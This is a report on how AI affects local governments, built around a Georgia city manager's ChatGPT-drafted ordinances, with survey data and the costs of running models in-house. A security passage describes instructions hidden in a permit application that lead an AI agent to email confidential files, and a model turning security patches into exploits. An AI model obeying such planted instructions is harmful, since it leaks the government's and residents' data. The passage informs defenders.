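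The theory behind this uses the same division of work as Ide and Talamàs's model, in which workers pass the problems they cannot solve to someone who knows more. Here, the firm also chooses how much its workers learn. Rank the problems from the most common to the rarest, and let z be the fraction of them that a worker learns to solve, starting with the most common. Let a be the cost of learning to solve every problem, h the time a manager spends on each question, and M the cost of a unit of the manager's time. F(z) is the share of all cases that the worker can handle. The firm chooses z to minimize

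az + hM(1 − F(z))

The first term is the cost of knowing and the second is the cost of asking. At the best z,

a = hMf(z)

where f(z) is the frequency of the rarest problem the worker has learned to solve. Beyond that point, problems are so rare that it is cheaper to ask. If knowledge becomes cheaper, the worker should learn more and ask less. If communication becomes cheaper, the reverse is true.

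For example, suppose problems become steadily rarer along the ranking, so that f(z) = 2(1 − z), with a = 0.4, h = 0.5 and M = 1. The table shows the effect of halving either a or h.

| | Kinds of problem the worker handles | Cases referred to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 16% |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 80% | 4% |
| Communication costs half as much | 20% | 64% |
| Both cost half as much | 60% | 16% |

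In the last row, the two effects cancel. If the cost of a manager's time stays the same, the worker's discretion depends only on the ratio of a to h. A technology that makes it much easier both to acquire knowledge and to communicate can therefore increase discretion, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The same reasoning applies one level up, to a plant manager who can decide or ask headquarters.

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, their interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They scored each of the decision questions from one (headquarters made all the decisions) to five (the plant manager did). The researchers combined the four answers into one measure of the manager's autonomy.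 To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and who assigned tasks. Workers had little discretion in most plants, and mostly set the pace in only 11%.

The researchers matched these answers with a market research company's records of each firm's technology. They treated two kinds of software as signs of easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software brings a company's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one system that managers can consult. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software helps workers solve problems on the factory floor. The researchers treated intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites, as a sign of easier communication.

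The results matched the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP, and workers had more in firms with design and manufacturing software. Both groups had less in firms with intranets. The opposite effects of ERP and intranets help rule out two simpler explanations. If computers mattered mainly because they helped units coordinate, both technologies should have increased autonomy. If computers mattered mainly because they gave headquarters better information, both should have reduced it.

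Firms choose their own software, so a company that already trusted its plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP for them. Bloom and colleagues addressed this by using each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, has its headquarters, because firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs between countries. Both methods strengthened the results, though the first is valid only if distance from Walldorf affects autonomy only through ERP.

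In the formal model of central control, local power depends on knowledge that headquarters cannot obtain. ERP put much local information into a system that headquarters could read, yet plant managers in firms with ERP had more autonomy. One possible reason is that headquarters still lacked the time to use that information. AI may remove that limit, so the ERP result is only partly reassuring for local governments.

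### AI as information and as communication

AI resembles ERP when a town clerk asks a model whether a state grant can pay for a new culvert. The clerk can then act without calling the state agency. AI resembles an intranet when the agency uses a model to answer questions from every town or read all their reports. The agency then has less reason to leave routine matters to the towns. A chatbot run by the state can do both, because it informs the clerk while giving the state a way to steer the clerk's decision.

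Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI does more to improve access to knowledge or to ease communication. It probably makes knowledge much easier to acquire for a small town, which had few experts to begin with, and communication much easier for a national agency that deals with thousands of towns. The theory does not predict which of these changes matters more in a given field, and no measurement from 2006 can show it.

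Bloom and colleagues cite research on trucking, where companies delegated less after on-board computers made it easier to check how carefully drivers drove. Better measurement of results can have the opposite effect, because an organization that can reward results has less need to control methods. A housing agency that uses AI to read every check its grant recipients write is monitoring their methods. If it instead used AI to measure how many people they housed, and for how long, it could let them spend the money as they liked.

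All of this assumes that people make the decisions and technology helps them. In a brief extension of their model, Bloom and colleagues consider a machine that takes over the most routine tasks altogether. This shrinks the worker's share without making it worthwhile for the worker to learn anything harder. For example, suppose a worker handles 60 of 100 kinds of problem and a manager handles the other 40. If a machine takes over the easiest 30, the worker is left with 30 and the manager still has 40.

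This extension does not cover AI that can also handle the manager's problems. If an AI system processes a town's building permits from application to approval, the clerk's autonomy and the supervisor's matter less than who writes the system's instructions and who can override its results. The survey did not measure that kind of control.

Its plant managers also differ from mayors because they have only the authority that headquarters gives them, which Breton calls delegation. The findings are therefore most relevant to local offices of a national agency, or to towns that carry out national programs. Where a constitution gives a canton its own powers, easier communication may lead to more requests and advice from the national government, but it does not by itself let that government give the canton orders.

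### Computers in American city governments

From 1973 to 1978, the Urban Information Systems project at the University of California, Irvine, studied computing in American city governments. In the resulting book, *Computers and Politics* (1982), James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer reported that computing mostly reinforced the power of those who already held it.

An earlier article, *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979), shows how the project reached this conclusion. Kraemer and Dutton studied 42 cities with more than 50,000 residents, using questionnaires and field visits that took an average of three person-weeks per city. They looked for power shifts, which they defined as one person's gain in the ability to influence decisions at another's expense. Some scholars expected computers to help professional managers, who could use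 them to supervise staff. Others expected power to go to technical experts, to elected politicians or to all of these groups together. The remaining possibility was that computers would help whoever was already in charge.

The last prediction fit best. Computing tended to strengthen whichever official already dominated the city government, whether a professional manager or a strong mayor, because those who control a government also decide which systems it buys and what the systems are for. The effects were limited because officials did not use computers much. Any given type of official generally used data banks, which held facts about residents and the local economy, in only about 10% of the cities. Officials made wider use of records of the government's own operations.

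Local governments also favored their own efficiency over new services when choosing what to computerize, even though other uses were available. In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) analyzed a survey of more than 700 cities and counties, about 80% of which replied. They compared the 264 computer applications that at least one local government had used with those that governments typically installed. Applications that served residents directly, without exerting much control over them, made up 19% of the 264 but only about 12% of those in use. Administrative applications made up 61% of the 264 and 68% of those in use.

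Information that flowed upward had a clearer effect on the balance of power between ranks. Dutton and Kraemer, in *Technology and Urban Management*, argue that the more a city designed its systems to inform top managers, the more control those managers gained over lower-level managers and staff. Bloom and colleagues, using different measures, later found a similar effect for intranets.

Kraemer and Dutton studied power within city governments, and they caution that their results are only suggestive about how computing affects a city's influence over other organizations. If the pattern also held between governments, AI would strengthen whichever level already holds most of the power, which is the cantons in some countries and the ministries in others.

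Cheap AI could weaken this pattern because a clerk can open a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a city computer in the 1970s was a major purchase that needed the support of the city's leaders. AI that does the work itself is more like those older computers. An agent that issues permits or pays bills needs access to the government's records and accounts, and the people who already run the government decide whether to grant it.

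## Kingsland, Georgia and other small governments that use chatbots

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people near Georgia's border with Florida, has an unusually detailed record of how a small government uses a chatbot. Its elected council employs a city manager, Lee Spell, who has run the administration since 2014. In the fall of 2026, reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. Some governments refused on legal grounds, many were still searching when Hsieh published, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell sent his whole ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh compared the sessions with the laws the city adopted and published the results in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

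### A city manager with several jobs

Kingsland has few staff, so Spell often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He used a free account, which limits the choice of models and usually excludes OpenAI's most advanced ones. Spell told Hsieh that using ChatGPT for routine work left him time to go out and help manage construction projects.

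At first Spell used ChatGPT mainly for chores such as revising emails. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of the investigation, reports that he went from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several exchanges almost every weekday by the spring of 2025, and that the subjects became more serious. ChatGPT drafted rules on zoning exceptions, city employees' benefits and the city manager's powers.

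Some of this was paperwork that federal law requires. In April 2024, ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write a policy under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnant employees. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the city also adopted a policy against discrimination in federally funded programs four days after Spell entered a single prompt, changing only the contact details. A city without a lawyer can now meet such requirements almost for free. But doing so doesn't make the city more independent, and a policy helps a pregnant employee only if her supervisor knows what is in it.

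In October 2025, Spell sent ChatGPT a short request for draft rules on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through the pipes. ChatGPT produced a draft and offered to turn it into a complete ordinance, and Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection dates, followed by a guide for staff and water customers, and he accepted both. The session took about three minutes, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

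Those offers were a feature of ChatGPT. From April 2025, it ended more than half of its replies to Spell by proposing a specific next step. He did not always accept, but each offer made it easier to add a rule than to ask whether the city needed it.

The water superintendent later told Hsieh that a $25 annual registration fee in the package should have been a one-time charge, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the superintendent did not recognize another of the fees. A brief conversation with the superintendent before the vote would probably have caught both problems.

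Other texts had gaps. In March 2025, Spell asked for rules on tiny houses that would limit their effect on existing neighborhoods. Hsieh showed the result to a planning official from another county, who found many provisions vague. One set a minimum distance but didn't specify whether it was measured to the nearest house or to the property line. When Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell said one would have to ask GPT where they came from.

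Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written only when it needs no changes. The transcripts cannot disprove this because they record only the chats, not any later review. Drafting a law in a three-minute session and then reading it carefully for two weeks would be reasonable, but whatever review took place in those two weeks did not catch the wrong fee.

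### The data center ordinance

In late 2025, Spell began hearing talk of a data center in Kingsland, which had no standards for such projects. He found draft rules from DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23 he pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in less than a minute. ChatGPT went on to write and edit most of the final document, including the preamble and the standards for water, noise and generator testing.

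The council passed the ordinance on March 9, 2026, by three votes to none, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member who did not know who had written it praised it as "really good work".

The rules were fairly demanding. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that large data centers needed a special permit and had to submit plans for power, water, sewage and stormwater. Several details match DeKalb County's summary of a later version of its own draft, on the county's *Data Center Text Amendment* page.

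| | DeKalb's draft (later version) | Kingsland's ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from residential zones | 500 feet, or 300 along a major road | 500 feet, or 300 in some cases |
| Buffer next to non-industrial land | 100 feet | 100 feet |
| Zones for large data centers | Light and heavy industrial | Light and heavy industrial |
| Cooling | Closed loop, or another water-saving system that the county's water department approves | Closed loop, unless the city manager waives the requirement |

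The third row contains a mistake, because DeKalb has a heavy industrial zone but Kingsland's code does not. The phrase was probably left over from the county's draft, and nobody who knew Kingsland's zoning map removed it. The last row is concerning for a different reason. Kingsland's exception let the official who had submitted the ordinance waive one of its main protections, while DeKalb's depends on the judgment of a technical department.

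The draft that Spell copied was also unfinished. DeKalb County (2025) had developed it with its water department and information from the regional power company, a regional planning body, data center developers and the public. In August 2025, none of the county's five community councils recommended approval, and two recommended denial. In November, DeKalb's planning staff recommended a delay. The county commission unanimously rejected the rules on June 23, 2026, after about a year of work, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). County staff acknowledged that their project could not address all of the community's concerns. By then, Kingsland had made an earlier version law.

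Eleven days after the vote on the ordinance, the businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group, and learned that the city had adopted the ordinance without a public hearing. Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Later that day, while writing an email to Floore, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a passage "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

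By early May, Spell had apologized in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The commander of the nearby Kings Bay submarine base asked the mayor to postpone the rezoning because of risks to the area's water, power supply and ecosystems. The mayor replied that the council would be guided by residents, who had responded in large numbers. Tovey withdrew the application on May 4, hours before the planning board was to consider it (The Current, *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County*, 2026).

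Spell then recommended a moratorium, a temporary halt to new applications. The surrounding county adopted its own six-month moratorium, which covered only land outside the cities, according to The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). The Current's *The Tide* (2026) reports that in June an environmental advocate told another council in the region that Kingsland had imposed its moratorium too. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

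### What ChatGPT added and what it could not supply

With a free ChatGPT account, Kingsland got a long, well-organized draft on a technical subject almost immediately. Without it, Spell could have adapted DeKalb's rules by hand, paid an outside lawyer, or done nothing, in which case Tovey's application would have reached a city with no standards. Even a flawed ordinance gave residents something specific to discuss. This is the kind of help that supporters of the local side expect from AI.

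Most of the technical content, though, came from DeKalb. The county has planners and a water department, and it had worked out how far a data center should stand from homes and which studies a developer should provide. ChatGPT made it easy for a small city to borrow that work. Towns copied one another's ordinances long before AI, and the hard part has always been deciding which provisions fit. An official who retypes a rule about heavy industrial zones may stop to wonder whether the town has one. ChatGPT removed the need to retype, and so removed one chance to notice a provision that didn't fit.

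A better model would probably have avoided some of the errors. If Spell had given a strong model the city's full zoning code and asked it to check the draft, the model would probably have found the missing district. It could also have listed the steps that Georgia law requires before a zoning change. The errors came as much from how Spell used the tool as from the tool's limits, and they should become rarer as models improve.

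However, no model could have known what the superintendent intended the registration fee to be, because nobody had written it down. This was the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek described. Only the superintendent knew the intended fee, and the person who needed it was a few minutes away. A model also cannot hold the public hearing. Residents might have objected to the waiver or asked why the rules allowed 300 feet in some places, and an elected council has to decide how much noise a neighborhood should put up with in return for tax revenue.

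AI's speed does not explain the missing hearing. Georgia requires local governments to announce a zoning hearing in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days in advance. Eleven weeks passed between Spell's first prompt and the council's vote, which was enough time for the notice and the hearing.

Jones County, also in Georgia, made a similar procedural mistake with no reported use of AI. It adopted data center rules in September 2025, and a developer soon proposed a project on more than 600 acres. The county then rescinded the rules because it had announced them too late, according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due legal issues* (2025). One commissioner said the error could have exposed the county to lawsuits from developers. The two cases are so similar that AI cannot be the whole explanation for Kingsland's mistake. Local governments without experienced planning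 lawyers make such mistakes anyway, though AI did not prevent the one in Kingsland.

The commissioner's warning also bears on a small city's strength against developers. A developer with good lawyers can attack an ordinance that refers to a nonexistent zone or that skipped a required hearing. A small city may therefore feel better protected by an AI-drafted ordinance that is weak in court. Slower procedures guard against this. In Statesboro, another Georgia city, the mayor defended the data center ordinance by pointing out that the city had started months earlier and was holding its second hearing, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*.

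Kingsland's experience fits what Kraemer and Dutton found in the 1970s, when computing strengthened whichever official already dominated a city government. A part-time council generally depends on its manager for drafts. With ChatGPT, the manager could produce many more, including drafts about his own powers. The council had no more time to read them and did not know how he had written them. Kingsland had no documented AI policy.

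The low price contributed to this, because nobody has to ask a council for a free account. When College Park, a city near Atlanta, considered paying $54,000 for a chatbot to answer residents' questions, council members debated it in public. One doubted that it could deal with residents' concerns, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *College Park considers $54K AI chatbot to aid residents*. The AI that shaped Kingsland's laws therefore received less scrutiny than a customer service tool with no role in lawmaking.

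### What surveys show about other small governments

Kingsland's city manager was the only official who gave Hsieh a full chatbot history. Officials who use AI more carefully may have had less to release, and careless users had good reason to refuse. Determining how common such use is requires evidence from beyond this one city.

Local officials in Washington State also use chatbots, according to thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs obtained by the reporter Nate Sanford. His Online Journalism Awards summary of *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) lists policy documents, talking points, updates to long-term city plans, responses to auditors and replies to residents' emails. The article opens with a letter in which Bellingham's mayor urged the state to give the Lummi Nation a grant for a crime victims coordinator. Applicants use such letters to compete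 for grants.

Bellingham, however, has more than 90,000 residents, and some larger cities use the same tools. *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the mayor of San Jose, a city of nearly a million, relies on ChatGPT for part of his work. Transformer cites a Gallup finding that, across all levels of American government, more than 40% of employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. These examples and figures don't show how much the smallest governments use AI.

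In 2026, the Whitburn Center for Governance and Policy Research at the University of Wisconsin-Oshkosh emailed a survey to the leaders of 175 cities and 404 villages in Wisconsin. According to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026), about 16% of those who replied used AI frequently, 49% occasionally, 21% rarely and 13% not at all. The governments that used it at least occasionally had an average population of 7,403, compared with 2,279 for the others.

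AI adoption in Wisconsin seems to rise with size even among small places. Kingsland, with 20,000 people, is nearly three times as large as the average government in the group that uses AI more. The survey suggests that the smallest villages use AI less, though one might expect them to use it most if it mainly helped governments with the fewest specialists.

This is weak evidence, though, because only 92 of the 579 leaders (16%) replied. About 60 of them used AI at least occasionally. If none of the leaders who didn't reply used it that often, the share for all 579 governments would be 10%, and if all of them did, it would be 94%. The true share is surely between these extremes, but leaders interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The average populations also depend heavily on a few large places. A single city of 100,000 people would add almost 1,700 to the average for a group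 of 60.

These governments make modest use of AI. About 58% of the users limited it to internal tasks such as drafting emails, and 13% offered the public something, such as a chatbot. Only 2%, which is one or two governments in a survey of this size, used it with large amounts of data on big, complex problems, such as reducing a backlog of benefit claims. Respondents saw the most promise in communication with residents, followed by budget modeling and policy analysis. Most felt unprepared, and few had policies on AI.

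A Pennsylvania survey from July 2026 suggests why. Pitt Cyber, an institute at the University of Pittsburgh, received 35 responses, and half of the respondents named lack of expertise as the main barrier to using AI. With so few responses, the exact figure means little, but the finding still casts some doubt on the view that AI will replace missing specialists. A town needs some skill to choose a tool, give it the right documents and recognize a bad answer, and the towns that most need help have the least of that skill.

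This barrier may be lower for a chatbot than for other software. Spell needed no training to start, and users can ask a model how to use it. But judging a draft ordinance is harder than requesting one. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that smaller governments feel pressure to keep up with their peers, often before they have rules or training. She sees public employees use AI's output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

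The smallest governments are missing from most of this research. The Wisconsin survey went only to cities and villages, which left out the state's more than 1,200 towns. Towns there are a separate kind of local government that covers mainly rural land, and many have fewer than 1,000 residents. Researchers often set a minimum size, as Kraemer and Dutton did, so that the governments they compare have similar departments.

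Even surveys that include tiny governments may get few replies from them. Some of these governments have no manager and no office that is open every day, and their only clerk may not have time for a questionnaire about AI. A town may also report that it does not use AI because the official who replies does not know that the clerk uses a chatbot at home. The surveys therefore provide the least information about the places where AI could matter most, and the Danish merger studies have the same gap.

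### Whether small governments are catching up

Surveys of chatbot use cannot show whether small governments are becoming more competent relative to large ones. That requires measuring the results of their work, but trials in government have more often measured time. In Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot, described in a 2025 state report, 175 state employees took part and estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it.

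An hour and a half a day would be a large gain, but the employees estimated it themselves. They also worked for one of the country's larger state governments, which had chosen the tool and trained them to use it. A clerk with a free account might save less time, but a clerk who does five people's jobs has more unfamiliar documents to write and so might equally save more.

Time saved is also a poor measure of quality. Spell's backflow session produced an ordinance, a list of fees and a guide in three minutes, a job that could easily have taken a person several days. An assessment of the benefits would have to weigh that saving against the time staff later spent correcting the fee and any money residents paid by mistake. For the data center ordinance, it would have to include the apology, the proposed suspension and the work of starting again.

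A useful trial would give the same tasks, such as reviewing a contract or drafting a permit rule, to small and large governments with and without AI. Experts would grade the results without knowing the size of the government or whether it had used AI. If large governments scored 80 out of 100 without AI and 90 with it, while small ones went from 40 to 65, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 25.

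AI's effect on the gap between large and small governments depends on the share of each that uses it, as well as on how much each user gains. If 80% of large governments used AI and gained 10 points each, while 40% of small ones used it and gained 25 points each, the average gain would be 0.8 × 10 = 8 points for large governments and 0.4 × 25 = 10 points for small ones. The gap would narrow by only 2 points. If every user gained the same amount, the gap would widen. When large governments are twice as likely to use AI, the gap narrows only if each small government that uses it gains more than twice as much as each large one.

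Neither the Wisconsin survey nor the Pennsylvania pilot made such a comparison. Until researchers do, nobody can know whether the gap is closing. The case that small governments are catching up rests on the sensible argument that people with the least help have the most to gain, and on examples such as Kingsland, where mistakes offset part of the gain.

### Reliance on AI and the loss of local knowledge

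Hsieh considers Kingsland an example of how AI can gradually erode human judgment. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains how this could happen to a whole community, even if AI gives good advice.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. Each makes the other more valuable. For data centers, general knowledge includes how much noise the cooling fans make and which rules have worked elsewhere, while particular knowledge includes Kingsland's zoning map. People who study their own situation also add a little to the general knowledge. They ignore that benefit when deciding how much to study, because it goes mostly to other people.

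AI that advises people on their particular situation gives them less reason to study it themselves. Their decisions improve at first, but they produce less new general knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the shared stock of general knowledge eventually shrinks to nothing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this knowledge collapse.

A simple example shows the timing. Suppose the quality of a decision equals general knowledge multiplied by particular knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. General knowledge starts at 1. Officials working without AI reach 0.5 on particular knowledge, and their work is just enough to keep general knowledge up to date. AI raises particular knowledge to 0.8, but officials investigate so little that general knowledge falls by 5% a year.

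| Years after adopting AI | General knowledge | Quality with AI | Quality without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

AI leaves the towns better off for nine years and worse off from the tenth, so a one-year trial would look like a great success. In the full model, more accurate advice can make people worse off in the long run, and the best level of accuracy is less than perfect. Better ways to collect and share what people learn always help, which is one reason for towns to pool their experience.

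DeKalb County had spent months on research and consultation by the time Spell copied its unfinished draft, and Kingsland used that work without adding to it. This does no harm when one small city does it. But if every county waited for another to do the research, there would be no good draft to copy, and models would keep repeating old rules even as data centers changed.

Kingsland differs from the model in one respect. In the model, people stop making an effort because AI's advice about their situation is good, but ChatGPT's advice about Kingsland included a zone that did not exist. Reliance on it grew anyway, probably because the drafts looked professional and the errors took months to surface. A town can therefore get out of the habit of checking AI's advice before that advice is reliable.

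The model's most pessimistic result depends on people being the main source of new general knowledge. AI could also add to that knowledge by comparing how hundreds of ordinances have worked in practice. But it would need records of what happened, such as noise complaints, water use and lawsuits. Small governments often keep poor records, and people would still have to take measurements such as noise levels.

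Defenders of AI in small towns reply that many of these places had no such expertise to lose. Kingsland had no in-house lawyer whose skills could fade, and no data center standards. A clerk who has never drafted an ordinance loses no skill by having ChatGPT draft one, and may learn something from reading it. For such a town, the realistic alternative to a mediocre AI draft is often an old template or no draft at all.

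This reply is convincing for specialist skills such as law and engineering, but less convincing for local knowledge, which small governments do have. The superintendent knew how the fee was supposed to work, and somebody at city hall presumably knew which industrial zones existed. Drafting a rule used to give a manager a reason to ask them. When a chatbot produces a complete draft in under a minute, that reason disappears unless the town requires consultation, for example by having the head of each affected department sign the draft before the council sees it.

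## Whether a small government can run its own model

When Kingsland's city manager drafted ordinances with ChatGPT, the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. The company could change the model, charge for it or withdraw it. A government can avoid this by self-hosting, which means downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. The download usually costs nothing, but the government also needs a computer with enough memory, software that lets staff use the model, protection against attackers and someone to maintain the system.

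### Hardware, software and people

A computer must hold all of a model's parameters, or weights, in fast memory while the model runs. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, makes the model much smaller and usually only slightly worse. The table shows the result for three American models from 2026.

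| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 501 billion | 501 GB | 251 GB |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |

At 4 bits, Gemma fits on a single graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, priced the card at under $2,500 in August 2025. It probably costs more now, because AI data centers have made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC expected the same shortage to raise the average smartphone price by about 29% in 2026, Android Authority reported that December.

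The two larger models need a server with several processors. Each model has many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). This reduces computation, but all the parts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has 1,128 GB of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, Ergo would fill nearly all of it and leave little room for the documents that staff want the model to read.

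Models that run on cheaper hardware are weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. In September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model. The best open-weight model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single processor scored 23 points below. The strongest open-weight model therefore seems to need more than one server.

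Staff may be harder to find than hardware. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed professional software developers and found that projects using open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday use than those using closed models. Among 1,411 respondents, 27% named computing costs as a challenge, 26% security and compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers who gave up on open models complained more about day-to-day operation than those who kept them, but no more about costs. Many counties employ no professional software developers.

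Security also takes skill. An attacker can hide instructions in a permit application, such as an order to email confidential files, and an AI agent that reads the application may follow them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it may resist such hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. The software around the model must also be updated quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the newer GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A county that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks.

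### The cost for a county with 200 staff

Suppose a county has 200 office staff, and each uses 50,000 tokens a day, or about 37,000 words. Together they use 10 million tokens a day, or about 350 a second over eight hours. Suppose also that the model reads 8 million of these tokens, in documents such as contracts and regulations, and writes the other 2 million.

A single graphics card running a small model like Gemma could handle the county's average load of about 70 written tokens a second. For each token it writes, the card has to read all of Gemma's weights from memory, about 15.5 GB at 4 bits. The RTX 5090 can read about 1,790 GB a second, so it can write at most 1,790 / 15.5 ≈ 115 tokens a second for one user. It can write more in total by serving several users with each pass through the weights, and it takes in documents much faster than it writes. Real speeds are lower than the theoretical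 limit and requests come in bursts, so the county might buy four cards to shorten the wait and have a spare.

Renting costs surprisingly little. In its test of V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, listed DeepSeek's prices as $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written. The county would pay

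8 × $1.74 + 2 × $3.48 = $20.88 a day

or about $5,200 over 250 working days. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model that CAISI rated about as capable, cost $0.75 and $4.50 per million, which comes to $3,750 a year. In August, as Mozilla reports, DeepSeek raised its prices for written tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. If its price for reading stayed the same, the county's bill would now be between $7,500 and $11,500.

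For owned hardware, we assume that a workstation with four graphics cards costs $20,000, a server with eight H200s costs $350,000, and both last four years. We also assume annual costs of $1,000 for the workstation's electricity, $10,000 for the server's, and $120,000 for a full-time administrator.

| Option | Cost per year | Quality | Administrator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPT-5.4 mini | $3,750 | Close to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Very little |
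| Rented DeepSeek V4 Pro | $5,200 to $11,500 | About 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026 | Very little |
| Own workstation | $36,000 | At best about 23 index points below the leader | One quarter |
| Own server | $157,500 | At best about 10 index points below the leader | One half |

The hardware prices are rough, but they barely affect the result. Even if the workstation and electricity were free, a quarter of an administrator's time would cost the county $30,000, more than twice the highest estimate for renting DeepSeek's model. A leading closed model would cost more to rent than DeepSeek's. Mozilla found that one open model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

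Owning a server is expensive mainly because the county would use so little of its capacity. County staff work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a commercial provider can serve customers elsewhere during the remaining hours and spread its engineers' salaries over all its customers. Oates's theorem assumes there are no such economies of scale. Owning the server would cost the same as renting DeepSeek's model only if the county used 14 to 30 times as many tokens, or if that many similar counties shared the server and it could handle their combined use.

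AI agents could push use that high, since an agent may process millions of tokens on one long task. But much of this is the same text reread at every step, and providers charge far less for that, so heavy use does not necessarily make owning cheaper. DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million tokens for repeated text, under 1% of its normal price. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cyberattacks of up to 100 million tokens each for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that such a run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

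Falling prices are another reason to wait before buying. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on several standard tests fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, the county's $5,200 bill would fall to between $520 and $1,040 in a year for the same quality. An owner would get part of that gain by downloading more efficient models, which account for roughly a threefold improvement a year by the paper's estimate, but would be stuck with old processors.

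Prices may not keep falling this quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. If providers raise prices or ration access as a result, a county with its own hardware would be protected. At current prices, though, a county would need a reason other than cost to run its own model. One is confidentiality, since the county could use the model on child protection files without sending them to an outside company.

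### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from three months to ten, partly because researchers measure the lag differently. The simplest method is to take the best open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for December 3, 2026, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the top open-weight score, 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model on December 3 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

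By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it had reached 93 days by December 3.

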